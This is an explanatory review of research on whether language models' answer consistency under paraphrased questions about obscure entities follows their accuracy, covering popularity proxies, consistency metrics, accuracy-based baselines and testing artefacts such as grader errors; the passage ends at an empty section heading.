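# Does paraphrase consistency on rare entities track accuracy, or vary independently?

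## What do popularity, accuracy and consistency mean here?

Large language models are less accurate about obscure people, places and works, which researchers call rare or long-tail entities, than about famous ones. They also sometimes change a factual answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. These weaknesses may be related, because a model that has learned little about an entity may guess, and its guesses may vary with the wording. But they might also occur separately. A model might have learned a fact about an obscure person but produce it only under some wordings, or have learned nothing about the person and give the same wrong answer every time. In either case, consistency would provide information that accuracy does not.

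Alan Turing received his PhD from Princeton, and Josef Kittler, a specialist in pattern recognition, received his from Cambridge. Suppose someone asks a model where each man received his PhD, then which university awarded the PhD, then at what university he earned it. For Turing, a capable model will presumably answer "Princeton" three times, which is right and stable. For Kittler, it might answer "Surrey" three times, which is wrong and stable, or "Cambridge", "Surrey" and "Edinburgh", which is unstable and right once. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave the Surrey answer. Kittler taught at Surrey for decades, so a model could guess it from loosely related text.

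A rewording counts as a paraphrase only if it asks for the same information and names the entity in the same way. "Where did Josef Kittler study?" is too broad, because the university where he took his first degree would also be a correct answer.

### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

The relevant measure of popularity should be exposure, meaning how often an entity occurs in the model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so researchers use substitutes. The most common is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly page views, partly because counting mentions across billions of words takes massive computation and can still give noisy estimates. The other common substitute is the number of statements about the entity in a database of structured facts, such as Wikipedia's companion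 Wikidata. Sun and colleagues used traffic (views or votes) where they had it, and otherwise the number of recorded facts or authored works.

Researchers can check these substitutes using OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted entity names across all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that text. For each of five entity types, they kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned, then compared the ranking by mentions with the ranking by page views. The correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.755 over all 2,000 entities, 0.41 within the popular group and 0.10 within the rare group. For rare people it was 0.003.

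Some of that contrast comes from the study's design. Leaving out the middle of the distribution raises the overall correlation, and correlations tend to shrink within a narrow range. Still, page views separate famous entities from obscure ones quite well, but are nearly useless for deciding which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training data.

Database counts look even weaker. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.255 between an entity's number of Wikidata statements and its mentions in an earlier OLMo corpus, though on a different and much larger set of entities. In the fact database behind *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), ESPN and Dell Technologies each have at least 15 incoming links, yet each name occurs only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

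Page views do somewhat better in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which compares them with the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name with no question around it. The average rank correlation was 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. But page views depend on who is reading. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found a correlation between English and Chinese page views of 0.62 for rivers and 0.16 for natural disasters.

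### Accuracy falls as popularity falls

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by turning Wikidata statements of 16 types into questions with a fixed template for each type. The strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, against roughly 35% of the whole set. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of question. Questions about an entity's country were an exception. Accuracy on them was high at every level of popularity, apparently because models could guess from the entity's name. On other types, models gave the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy scores therefore include correct guesses as well as stored facts, and guesses probably make up a larger share of the correct answers where a model knows less.

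Sun and colleagues built Head-to-Tail, a dataset of 18,171 questions. They sorted entities by popularity and divided them into head, torso and tail so that each group held a third of the total popularity. This put nearly all entities in the tail, including more than 99.9% of the film titles. GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of the head questions, 33.4% of the torso questions and 19.0% of the tail questions. The prompt invited models to reply "unsure", and GPT-4 gave wrong answers to only 15.9% of the tail questions and declined most of the rest.

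Those results describe models from 2022 and 2023, but the gap remains in later models, which know much more. Braslavski and colleagues divided the 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models in their RiDiC dataset into head, torso and tail by page views in 2024. GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote a text about each entity. Another model then split the text into single claims and checked each against the entity's Wikipedia page. The pages supported 74% of GPT-5's claims about head rivers and 50% of its claims about tail rivers. For disasters the figures were 88% and 63%, and for cars 77% and 63%.

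These scores are for long texts, not short answers. Obscure entities also tend to have pages with little detail, so the checker may find no support for a true claim. When it could also use Wikipedia search results, the gaps shrank by roughly half, to 13, 14 and 8 percentage points. This was mostly because scores for famous entities fell, which suggests that the extra material confused the checker. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but famous entities clearly score higher. RiDiC also leaves out entities whose pages were too short to check, so the rarest are missing.

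Two other tests from 2026 show the same trend. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity. GPT-5.4 recovered 38.7% of the reference facts for entities with at least 50 Wikidata statements, but 24.2% for those with fewer than 20. The share of its statements that the reference texts supported fell much less, from 79.2% to 75.7%, so the main difference with rare entities was that GPT-5.4 left out more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The best models answered nearly all the questions in the two easiest tiers correctly, but only about 22–28% in the hardest, partly through lucky guesses. Some of this decline is built into the test, because the tiers depend on which of six reference models could answer each question.

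### The consistency measures

The table below shows four facts, each worded three ways. The answers are invented for illustration, except "Surrey", "actor" and "Balliol", which are mistakes GPT-4 made on these questions in Head-to-Tail.

| Fact | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing's doctoral university | Princeton | Princeton | Princeton | Princeton |
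| Josef Kittler's doctoral university | Cambridge | Cambridge | Surrey | Cambridge |
| Profession of TJ Singh, known for the film *John Carter* | Visual effects | Actor | Actor | Actor |
| Sister college of Trinity College, Oxford | Churchill College, Cambridge | Balliol | Wadham | Exeter |

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, normally under one wording. Here it is 50% under the first wording, 25% under the second and 50% under the third, so a score from a single wording depends partly on which wording was chosen. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on the original question, average accuracy over all paraphrases (which would be 42% here), and the accuracy of the most frequent verdict for each question.

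Strict accuracy is the share of facts that the model gets right under every wording tried. Only the Turing fact qualifies, so strict accuracy is 25%. Any-wording accuracy is the share that the model gets right under at least one wording. The Kittler fact also qualifies here, so any-wording accuracy is 50%. As the tester adds wordings, strict accuracy can only fall or stay the same, while any-wording accuracy can only rise or stay the same.

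These rules can give very different accuracies on real data. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had models fill the blank in sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". BERT-large, a 2018 model, was 48.1% accurate with one standard wording, 29.5% under the strict rule and 65.7% under the any-wording rule.

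Researchers disagree about when a model counts as knowing a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly under different phrasings and also when the question is reversed, so that it gives the answer and asks for the subject. A far more lenient test, from He and colleagues, puts a yes-or-no question to a model in up to 36 versions, which differ in the names they use for the entities, and counts the fact as recognised if the model says yes to any of them. A model that tends to say yes would pass that test easily. The strict rule can miss facts the model knows, because failing on one awkward wording is enough to rule a fact out.

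Answer consistency is the share of pairs of paraphrases that receive the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Three wordings make three pairs per fact (*n* wordings make *n*(*n* − 1)/2), so the table's four facts give twelve pairs. All three pairs agree for Turing, one for Kittler, all three for Singh (though every answer there is wrong) and none for Trinity College, so consistency is 7/12, or 58%.

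Elazar and colleagues define consistency this way, and they state that it does not require correct answers. They included a baseline that ignores the entity and always gives the most common answer for that type of question. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Correctness consistency is the share of pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. The Trinity College row, which scored zero on answer consistency, scores 100% on this measure, and the total rises to ten pairs out of twelve, or 83%. A model that got every question about rare entities wrong would also get a perfect score on them. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses a similar measure, with labels such as correct, incorrect and abstained, so "Balliol" and "Wadham" would agree with each other because both are incorrect, but neither would agree with a refusal.

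The last measure, conditional consistency, is the chance that a model which answers a fact correctly under one wording also does so under another. It is calculated by taking each correct answer and checking the answers to the other two wordings. Turing's three correct answers give six comparisons, and the other answer is correct in all six. Kittler's two correct answers give four comparisons, and the other answer is correct in two. Conditional consistency is therefore eight out of ten, or 80%, overall and 50% for Kittler alone. Singh and Trinity College are excluded because the model didn't answer either correctly under any wording.

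Conditional consistency comes closest to measuring whether facts about rare entities are more fragile. It is hard to estimate for these entities because a model gets few of the facts right, and some of those only by luck. Several of these measures also depend mathematically on accuracy, so a low consistency score is not necessarily a separate finding.

### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that low consistency on rare entities reflects low accuracy. When a model lacks a fact, it guesses, and the guess changes with the wording, so entities with low accuracy also have low consistency. If this fully explains the inconsistency, then, excluding lucky guesses, a correct answer about Kittler should stay correct when the question is reworded about as often as a correct answer about Turing.

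The brittle-knowledge hypothesis holds that models have stored many facts about rare entities but produce them only under some wordings. Calderon and colleagues take this possibility seriously when they separate storing a fact from recalling it. If the hypothesis is right, conditional consistency should be lower for rare entities even after lucky hits are excluded.

The default-answer hypothesis is that when a model has no specific information about an entity, it may give the typical answer for that kind of question, such as "actor" for a name in a film's credits, however the question is worded. Answer consistency would then be high even though accuracy was low.

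A model can have both brittle knowledge and default answers, since they concern different facts. Brittle knowledge lowers answer consistency and default answers raise it, so a model with both could be about as consistent overall on rare entities as on famous ones.

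## How much of a consistency score follows from accuracy alone?

Suppose a model answers questions about famous people correctly for 90% of wordings, and questions about obscure people correctly for 10%. Its consistency scores for the two groups may differ greatly even if low accuracy is the only problem with its answers about obscure people. To show that answers about rare entities are unusually unstable, researchers therefore have to find more instability than low accuracy alone would produce, which basic probability can estimate.

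### The arithmetic for a single fact

Let *p* be the share of wordings under which the model answers a question about a given fact correctly. If we pick two wordings at random and treat them as independent draws, the chance that both answers are right is *p*², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise, one is right and the other wrong.

Correctness consistency is the sum of these two chances:

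*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Answer consistency also depends on *c*, the chance that two wrong answers coincide. Two right answers always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one, so answer consistency equals

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²*c*.

Some researchers instead score each answer, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and report the standard deviation of the scores across wordings. With 1-or-0 scores, if a fraction *p* of the answers is right, the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model is right half the time.

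The table below applies these formulas to made-up values. *c* would be 0.1 if there were ten equally likely wrong answers, and about 0.8 if nine out of ten wrong answers were the same.

| Share of wordings answered correctly (*p*) | Answer consistency if *c* = 0.1 | Answer consistency if *c* = 0.8 | Correctness consistency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
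| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.3 |

When the model is usually right, all the consistency measures give nearly the same result, because few pairs contain two wrong answers. When it is right only 10% of the time, 81% of pairs contain two wrong answers, and the score depends almost entirely on how the measure counts them.

The same model can therefore look less consistent on rare entities by one measure and more consistent by another. Suppose it is right half the time about moderately well-known entities and 10% of the time about rare ones. Answer consistency falls from 0.28 to 0.09 if its wrong answers are scattered, but rises from 0.45 to 0.66 if they mostly coincide. In both cases, correctness consistency rises from 0.50 to 0.82 and the standard deviation falls, which would also look like greater stability.

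Answer consistency is lowest when accuracy *p* equals *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 0.1, this happens at 9% accuracy, so consistency falls with accuracy over almost the whole range. If *c* is 0.8, it happens at 44% accuracy, and below that point consistency rises as accuracy falls.

### High consistency at very low accuracy

Results from real models show this floor effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* tests models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. It counts a question as unstable if the answers to its different wordings receive at least two different labels (correct, incorrect or not attempted). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was 38% accurate, and 30% of its questions were unstable. Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, was 0.9% accurate, and 4% of its questions were unstable. On a subset of the questions, the small model declined to answer 95% of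 the time, so its greater stability doesn't reflect more reliable knowledge.

Low accuracy doesn't guarantee stability under these labels, however. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, was 1.1% accurate, yet 47% of its questions were unstable. With so few correct answers, it must mostly have alternated between answering wrongly and declining. With three labels, correctness consistency becomes the sum of the squared shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. A model that never answers correctly but declines half the time would score 0.5, instead of the 1 it would get with two labels.

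The study also found that the gap between strict accuracy and any-wording accuracy tends to be widest for models of middling accuracy. *p*(1 − *p*) peaks there, so some of this widening would appear even if all models were equally sensitive to wording. The same effect could contribute to a result in another paper. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) found that answer scores varied more across wordings for popular entities than for rare ones.

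The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models from 2024 or earlier four-option questions from six general benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. When they plotted the share of questions on which a model never changed its answer against its accuracy, the points formed a U. The correlation was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models.

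Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weakest models are too simple to respond to rewording, but add that this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. A possible explanation is that some models always pick the same option number, which would make them right about a quarter of the time and perfectly consistent. The six weakest models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they all picked the same number throughout. A raw correlation between consistency and accuracy is therefore partly built in, and even its sign can depend on how accurate the tested models are.

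### What makes wrong answers coincide

The value of *c* depends partly on how many answers are possible. It is the sum of the squares of each wrong answer's share of the errors, so it is lowest when the model spreads its errors evenly. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1 and the two formulas give the same result. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so *c* is at least 1/3.

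Questions that look open can be nearly as restricted. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) used a revised version of the fill-in-the-blank test from Elazar and colleagues. For each type of fact, models could choose only among answers that occur in the dataset. A model choosing at random would agree with itself on 20% of pairs when the options were five continents, and on 0.2% when they were 500 universities.

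*Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in tests using three to ten paraphrases of each question in PopQA. The five models tested, from 2022 and 2023, were relatively consistent about capitals, colours, countries, religions and sports, which the researchers attributed to the small number of plausible answers. Accuracy was also fairly high in most of these categories, but it was low for religion. Models could therefore look consistent on a group of rare entities just because many of the questions are about religion, so a fair comparison has to use the same types of question for rare and famous entities.

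Consistency scores also depend on how strictly researchers match answers. Rabinovich and colleagues measured how similar two answers were in meaning, so "politician" and "German politician" scored 0.70. Such partial credit has the same effect as a higher *c*, because it makes scattered wrong answers score as more alike.

Newer models still repeat some of their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave consistent but wrong answers in 5.3% of paraphrase tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 6.4%. In a separate category of factual tests, the answers were identical in 193 of the 258 consistent but wrong cases.

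### Why average accuracy is not enough

The formulas describe one fact, but a published score covers many facts that differ in difficulty, so putting the average accuracy into the formulas can give a badly wrong baseline. Suppose two sets of rare facts both have an average accuracy of 10%. In the first set, the model answers each fact correctly under one wording in ten. In the second, it answers a tenth of the facts correctly under every wording and the rest under none. With *c* at 0.1, answer consistency is 0.09 for the first set and 0.19 for the second. Correctness consistency is 0.82 for the first and 1 for the second. Conditional consistency, which equals *p* for a single fact, is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

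Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out the general case for correctness consistency. If average accuracy is *A*, the score can't fall below 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), and it reaches that minimum only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Differences in difficulty raise the score above the minimum by twice the variance of *p* across problems. At 80% accuracy, correctness consistency can therefore be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.

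They tested this on two-option questions about everyday reasoning, with paraphrases written by people. On one dataset, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they trained further for the task, was 84.6% accurate and 90.1% consistent. The minimum possible consistency at that accuracy is 73.9%. They estimated that wording accounted for about 38% of the variance in whether answers were correct, and differences between problems for the rest. On another dataset, a simple model that looked only at words and short phrases was 52.4% accurate and 100% consistent.

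The effect can be much larger when a test mixes well-known and unknown entities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked 36 models about 136 entities in four wordings and judged whether each model recognised the entity. The overall recognition rate was 50–53%, so the formula with a single average *p* predicts about 50% agreement between two wordings, but the actual agreement was 90–91%. Apparently, each model recognised most entities either under almost any wording or not at all, and the disagreements were concentrated on borderline entities.

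Hagström and colleagues' results show a smaller gap of the same kind. LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, was 75% accurate under the standard wording. If every fact had a *p* of 0.75, answer consistency would be between 56% and 63%, depending on *c*, but actual consistency was 71%. Consistency above the simple baseline is thus normal and doesn't show that a model is unusually robust to rewording.

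Wordings can also differ in difficulty, which lowers agreement. If one wording succeeds 90% of the time and a clumsy one succeeds 10% of the time, independently of each other, they are both right or both wrong in only 18% of cases, compared with the 50% that their average accuracy would predict. Nearly identical wordings tend to succeed and fail together, so they agree more than their average accuracy predicts. Because answers to the same question are related, counting ten of them as ten independent results would make a finding look more certain than it is. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a statistical model that allows for this.

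The number of wordings also matters. In the invented example about Josef Kittler's doctorate, the model was right under two of three wordings. The formula gives a correctness consistency of 56%, but only one of the three pairs of different wordings agrees, or 33%. The formula's figure is higher because independent draws can pick the same wording twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. With *n* wordings, multiplying the predicted disagreement by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects for this. One of the measures in *Same Question, Different Answers* uses the uncorrected form, so its values would be somewhat higher if it compared only different wordings.

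### Adjusting for accuracy

Researchers who compare image-recognition systems with people faced this problem earlier. Two observers with 95% accuracy who make their mistakes independently will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. At 72% accuracy the figure is 60%. The paper concludes that this raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for expected agreement, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied it to such comparisons. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest possible gain (1 minus the expected agreement). For the RoBERTa result above, kappa is (0.901 − 0.739)/(1 − 0.739), or 0.62. A kappa of 0 would mean that correct answers were spread over the problems as if at random, and a kappa of 1 would mean that rewording never changed whether the model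 was right.

Kappa works poorly when accuracy is very high or very low. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when both observers are perfectly accurate, because its formula then divides by zero. The same happens when both are always wrong, and a model may come close to that on very rare entities. Kappa also can't be high if the two accuracies are very different, so a single bad wording can lower it.

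Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, adjusted for accuracy in another way. They asked models factual questions in 13 languages and compared direct answers with a method that works through each question in several languages and takes a majority vote. Agreement between answers in different languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. Accuracy rose too, so they sorted pairs of direct answers into three groups (both right, one right, both wrong) and measured how often the answers agreed in each. Applying those rates to the voting method's mix of pairs predicted 68.1% agreement, so higher accuracy explained about three-quarters of the gain.

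This adjustment would be less useful for finding brittle knowledge. Two right answers nearly always match and a right answer rarely matches a wrong one, so the unexplained six percentage points presumably come mostly from wrong answers that matched more often. A brittle fact produces many pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but the adjustment treats the number of such pairs as part of accuracy. Using it to compare rare and famous entities could show whether wrong answers match more often in one group, but not whether rephrasing a question is more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

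## How much apparent inconsistency comes from the test itself?

Even after adjusting for accuracy, every recorded disagreement still counts as a real inconsistency, though some may come from the test itself. A model may change its answer because the paraphrase slightly changed the question's meaning, or a grader may reject a correct answer because its wording was unexpected. If such errors are more common for rare entities than for famous ones, they could create a difference in consistency that doesn't reflect what the model knows.

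### Paraphrases that change the question

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases and then filter out the bad ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". A program removed near-copies of the original, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information. A smaller model then checked that the original and the paraphrase logically implied each other, which should catch paraphrases that add or drop a condition. People compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset.

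The remaining errors add up over many paraphrases. If 3% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults occur at random, about a fifth of questions with seven paraphrases will have at least one faulty paraphrase, and one can be enough to lower strict accuracy.

The researchers repeated their analysis of a maths dataset with GPT-5 as a second judge, keeping only paraphrases that both judges approved. They compared the verdict on the original wording with the most common verdict across wordings. For Llama-3 8B, a weak model, the two differed on 13.7% of questions before the stricter filtering and 13.1% after it. For GPT-4.1, the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The paper concludes that stricter filtering leaves its findings intact. This is true of the overall pattern, but faulty paraphrases may explain a good part of the small inconsistency in strong models.

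Faulty paraphrases may distort results more for famous entities, because they can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For rare entities, they often just replace one wrong answer with another. But a judge with no information about an entity might miss a change of meaning. There was little evidence of this in the human check, where agreement was 96.9% on SimpleQA, a benchmark on which most models get nearly every question wrong.

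### Awkward sentences and overlapping answers

Older tests automatically inserted names into several sentence templates for each type of fact, which produced flawed sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". In their 2023 study, Hagström and colleagues measured how consistency varied with such flaws. The table shows their results for LLaMA-65B, the largest model they tested.

| Feature of the test | Consistency with it | Consistency without it |
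|---|---|---|
| Awkward template in both sentences of a pair | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Unnatural answer, as in "named after Sun" | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Answer options that overlap, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Entity's name resembles the answer, as in "Nokia N9" and "Nokia" | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Each row compares different facts or templates, and the second row covers only three types of fact, so the differences don't come from the flaws alone. A current chat model isn't limited to a fixed list of answers and can write "the Sun", so the first two problems are probably smaller today.

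Templates and answer options depend on the type of fact, so they should affect rare and famous entities about equally if both groups get the same mix of questions. Names that contain the answer are a bigger problem because they let a model answer correctly and consistently about a phone that was not in its training data, which would hide a lack of knowledge about rare products.

### Names that several entities share

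A model may look inconsistent when a name fits two entities, because it can switch between them as the wording changes and answer correctly about each. Hagström and colleagues used a fact database that had two entries for the Audi R8, one for a racing prototype and one for a sports car. They removed such duplicates, along with items that had two recorded answers, such as the SNES-CD, a games console listed under both Sony and Nintendo.

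Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models from 2022–2024 on 49 names that can refer either to a company or to something else, such as an animal or a person. They asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year, and checked which meaning the model adopted, whether or not its answer was correct. When the question gave only the name, models adopted the right meaning 85.4% of the time when it was the one they generally preferred and 74.5% when it was not. When the question also named the type of entity, as in "company Apple", the figures rose to 99.0% and 85.1%. Adding a seemingly harmless word to a question can therefore change which entity the model answers about.

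When a name had several meanings, models usually preferred the one with more Wikipedia views. Asked for Boeing's date of birth, no model took the name to mean the company's founder. This problem affects rare entities more, because a name they share with something famous will usually be taken to mean the famous thing.

Newer models still differ in how they handle ambiguity. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 66 of 105 Irish queries by asking which place was meant. Three other models answered, but some of their answers were about Ohio instead of Ireland. Asking for clarification is sensible, but a grader would record it as "not attempted", so a model that asked under only some wordings would look inconsistent.

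### Graders that make mistakes

The simplest grader marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches an answer on a list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared this method with human judgments of 141 answers to open questions. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. If such rejections fell at random, a model that was always right would score only 51% on correctness consistency. But a model that repeats the same words gets the same verdict every time. False inconsistency arises when the question's wording changes the form of the answer, for example if one version elicits "Britain" and another "the United Kingdom".

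Using a language model as the grader reduces this problem. But on a later set of answers, a judge given only the listed answers and limited to a yes-or-no verdict still rejected 19.8% of correct answers and accepted 2.7% of wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar imbalance on legal questions, where a judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It sometimes rejected answers that were true but not specific enough.

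The judge accepts wrong answers less often than it rejects correct ones, but wrong acceptances matter more for rare entities. Suppose a model answers 5 out of 100 questions about rare entities correctly, and the judge makes errors at the rates Feng and colleagues found. It will accept about four of the correct answers and between two and three of the 95 wrong ones, so almost 40% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. For famous entities, with 90% accuracy, less than 1% will be wrong. Many of the wrongly accepted answers will presumably change or be rejected under another wording. Accepted answers about rare entities would then look fragile even if the model had stored every fact it really got right.

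Lists of accepted answers may also be less complete for rare entities. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its lists because many models kept giving the same valid synonym. Gaps would be harder to find this way for an obscure fact that few models know.

Graders also have to decide how specific an answer must be. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders were told to mark "December" as incorrect if the right answer was "December 20". Yona, Aharoni and Geva argue in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) that such rules can hide partial knowledge. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, it gave different days and months but always the correct year, 1958. An ordinary test would still count these answers as wrong and inconsistent.

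Accepting less specific answers did little on its own to raise accuracy, because models nearly always gave a detailed answer. Yona and colleagues therefore sampled several answers, had a model state what they had in common, and graded that statement against a list of answers at different levels of detail. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare entities. Requiring an exact date may therefore make models look especially inconsistent about rare people, even if they give the same year each time.

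The judge's verdicts can vary too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini reversed 7.9% of its verdicts when it judged the same material again, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions changed its verdicts more than rerunning the same instructions did. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at least 0.90 between identical runs but about 0.7 after a rewording.

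### Answers that change without any rewording

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Above zero, the same question can get different answers, as in the Bils example. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but small differences in how servers do the calculations can still change the answer.

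To isolate the effect of wording, researchers therefore have to repeat each wording as well as vary it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SimpleQA and two other question sets, one about common misconceptions and one of school maths problems. Each model answered seven wordings of each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. The paper compared how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

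Changing the wording caused more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the questions about misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B, an Alibaba model from 2025, disagreed with itself in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. More than a third of the disagreement between different wordings would therefore probably have occurred without any rewording. The difference between the two rates equals twice the variance, across wordings, of the model's chance of being right. This gives a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so the effect of wording is still substantial.

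The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which was right so rarely that wording could make almost no difference (a floor effect). A test on very rare entities would have the same problem.

At temperature zero, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, while runs of different wordings did so in up to 16.4%. Even a little noise can affect many questions. When the researchers reran the maths test at temperature zero, only 1.2–2.3% of individual verdicts changed, but the share of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5–11.6% of questions.

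Random variation probably affects measured consistency more for rare entities than for famous ones. A model that is guessing may give several answers similar probabilities, so its answer can change from run to run even if the wording has no effect. Faghih and colleagues did not compare the two groups. Researchers could do so by taking the disagreement between answers to paraphrases and subtracting the disagreement between repeated answers to the same question, separately for each group.

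Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how a missing baseline can mislead. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they altered the patient's gender, but it also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure does not by itself show gender bias. They recommend a baseline paraphrase that changes about as many words as the alteration under study. Tests of rare and famous entities would likewise need equally extensive rewording in both groups.

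### Is sensitivity to wording mostly an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from crude grading. They gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They graded the answers both with older methods, which compared the probabilities of the answer options or matched text by fixed rules, and with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

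The choice of grader made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the older method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The two methods gave similar results on a maths benchmark whose rules already recognised equivalent expressions. Two older models also became much more stable under the new grader, so better models alone don't explain the improvement.

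This is strong evidence that poor grading can make a benchmark score look unstable. But answers to individual questions may still vary when the score is stable, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. The study's human graders found that the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 73% of the questions they checked. For Gemma-2 on a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

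The result for open factual questions is even weaker evidence about paraphrases, because Hua and colleagues did not reword the SimpleQA questions. They only put a sentence in front of each one, such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question."

Even so, GPT-4.1-mini's correctness changed on six of the 50 SimpleQA questions that people graded. The model answers few SimpleQA questions correctly, with an accuracy of about 16% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. If it did equally well on these 50, it must have failed under at least one instruction on more than two-fifths of the questions it ever got right. This is only a rough estimate because there are so few questions.

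The repeated-sampling experiment by Faghih and colleagues also used language models to grade answers to the factual questions, and wording still mattered. Better grading removes some of the apparent inconsistency, but not all of it.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A test that compares consistency on rare and famous entities should:

- use the same types of question and equally extensive rewording for both groups, and have people check a sample of paraphrases from each;
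- name the entity identically in every wording, and leave out names that are ambiguous or contain the answer;
- state how specific the answer should be, for example by asking for a year instead of a date;
- grade answers by meaning, with the same grader for every wording, and have people check the accepted answers about rare entities;
- repeat each wording several times to measure random variation in each group;
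- report how often individual questions change between right and wrong, as well as average accuracy.

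## Do consistency and accuracy rise and fall together across entities?

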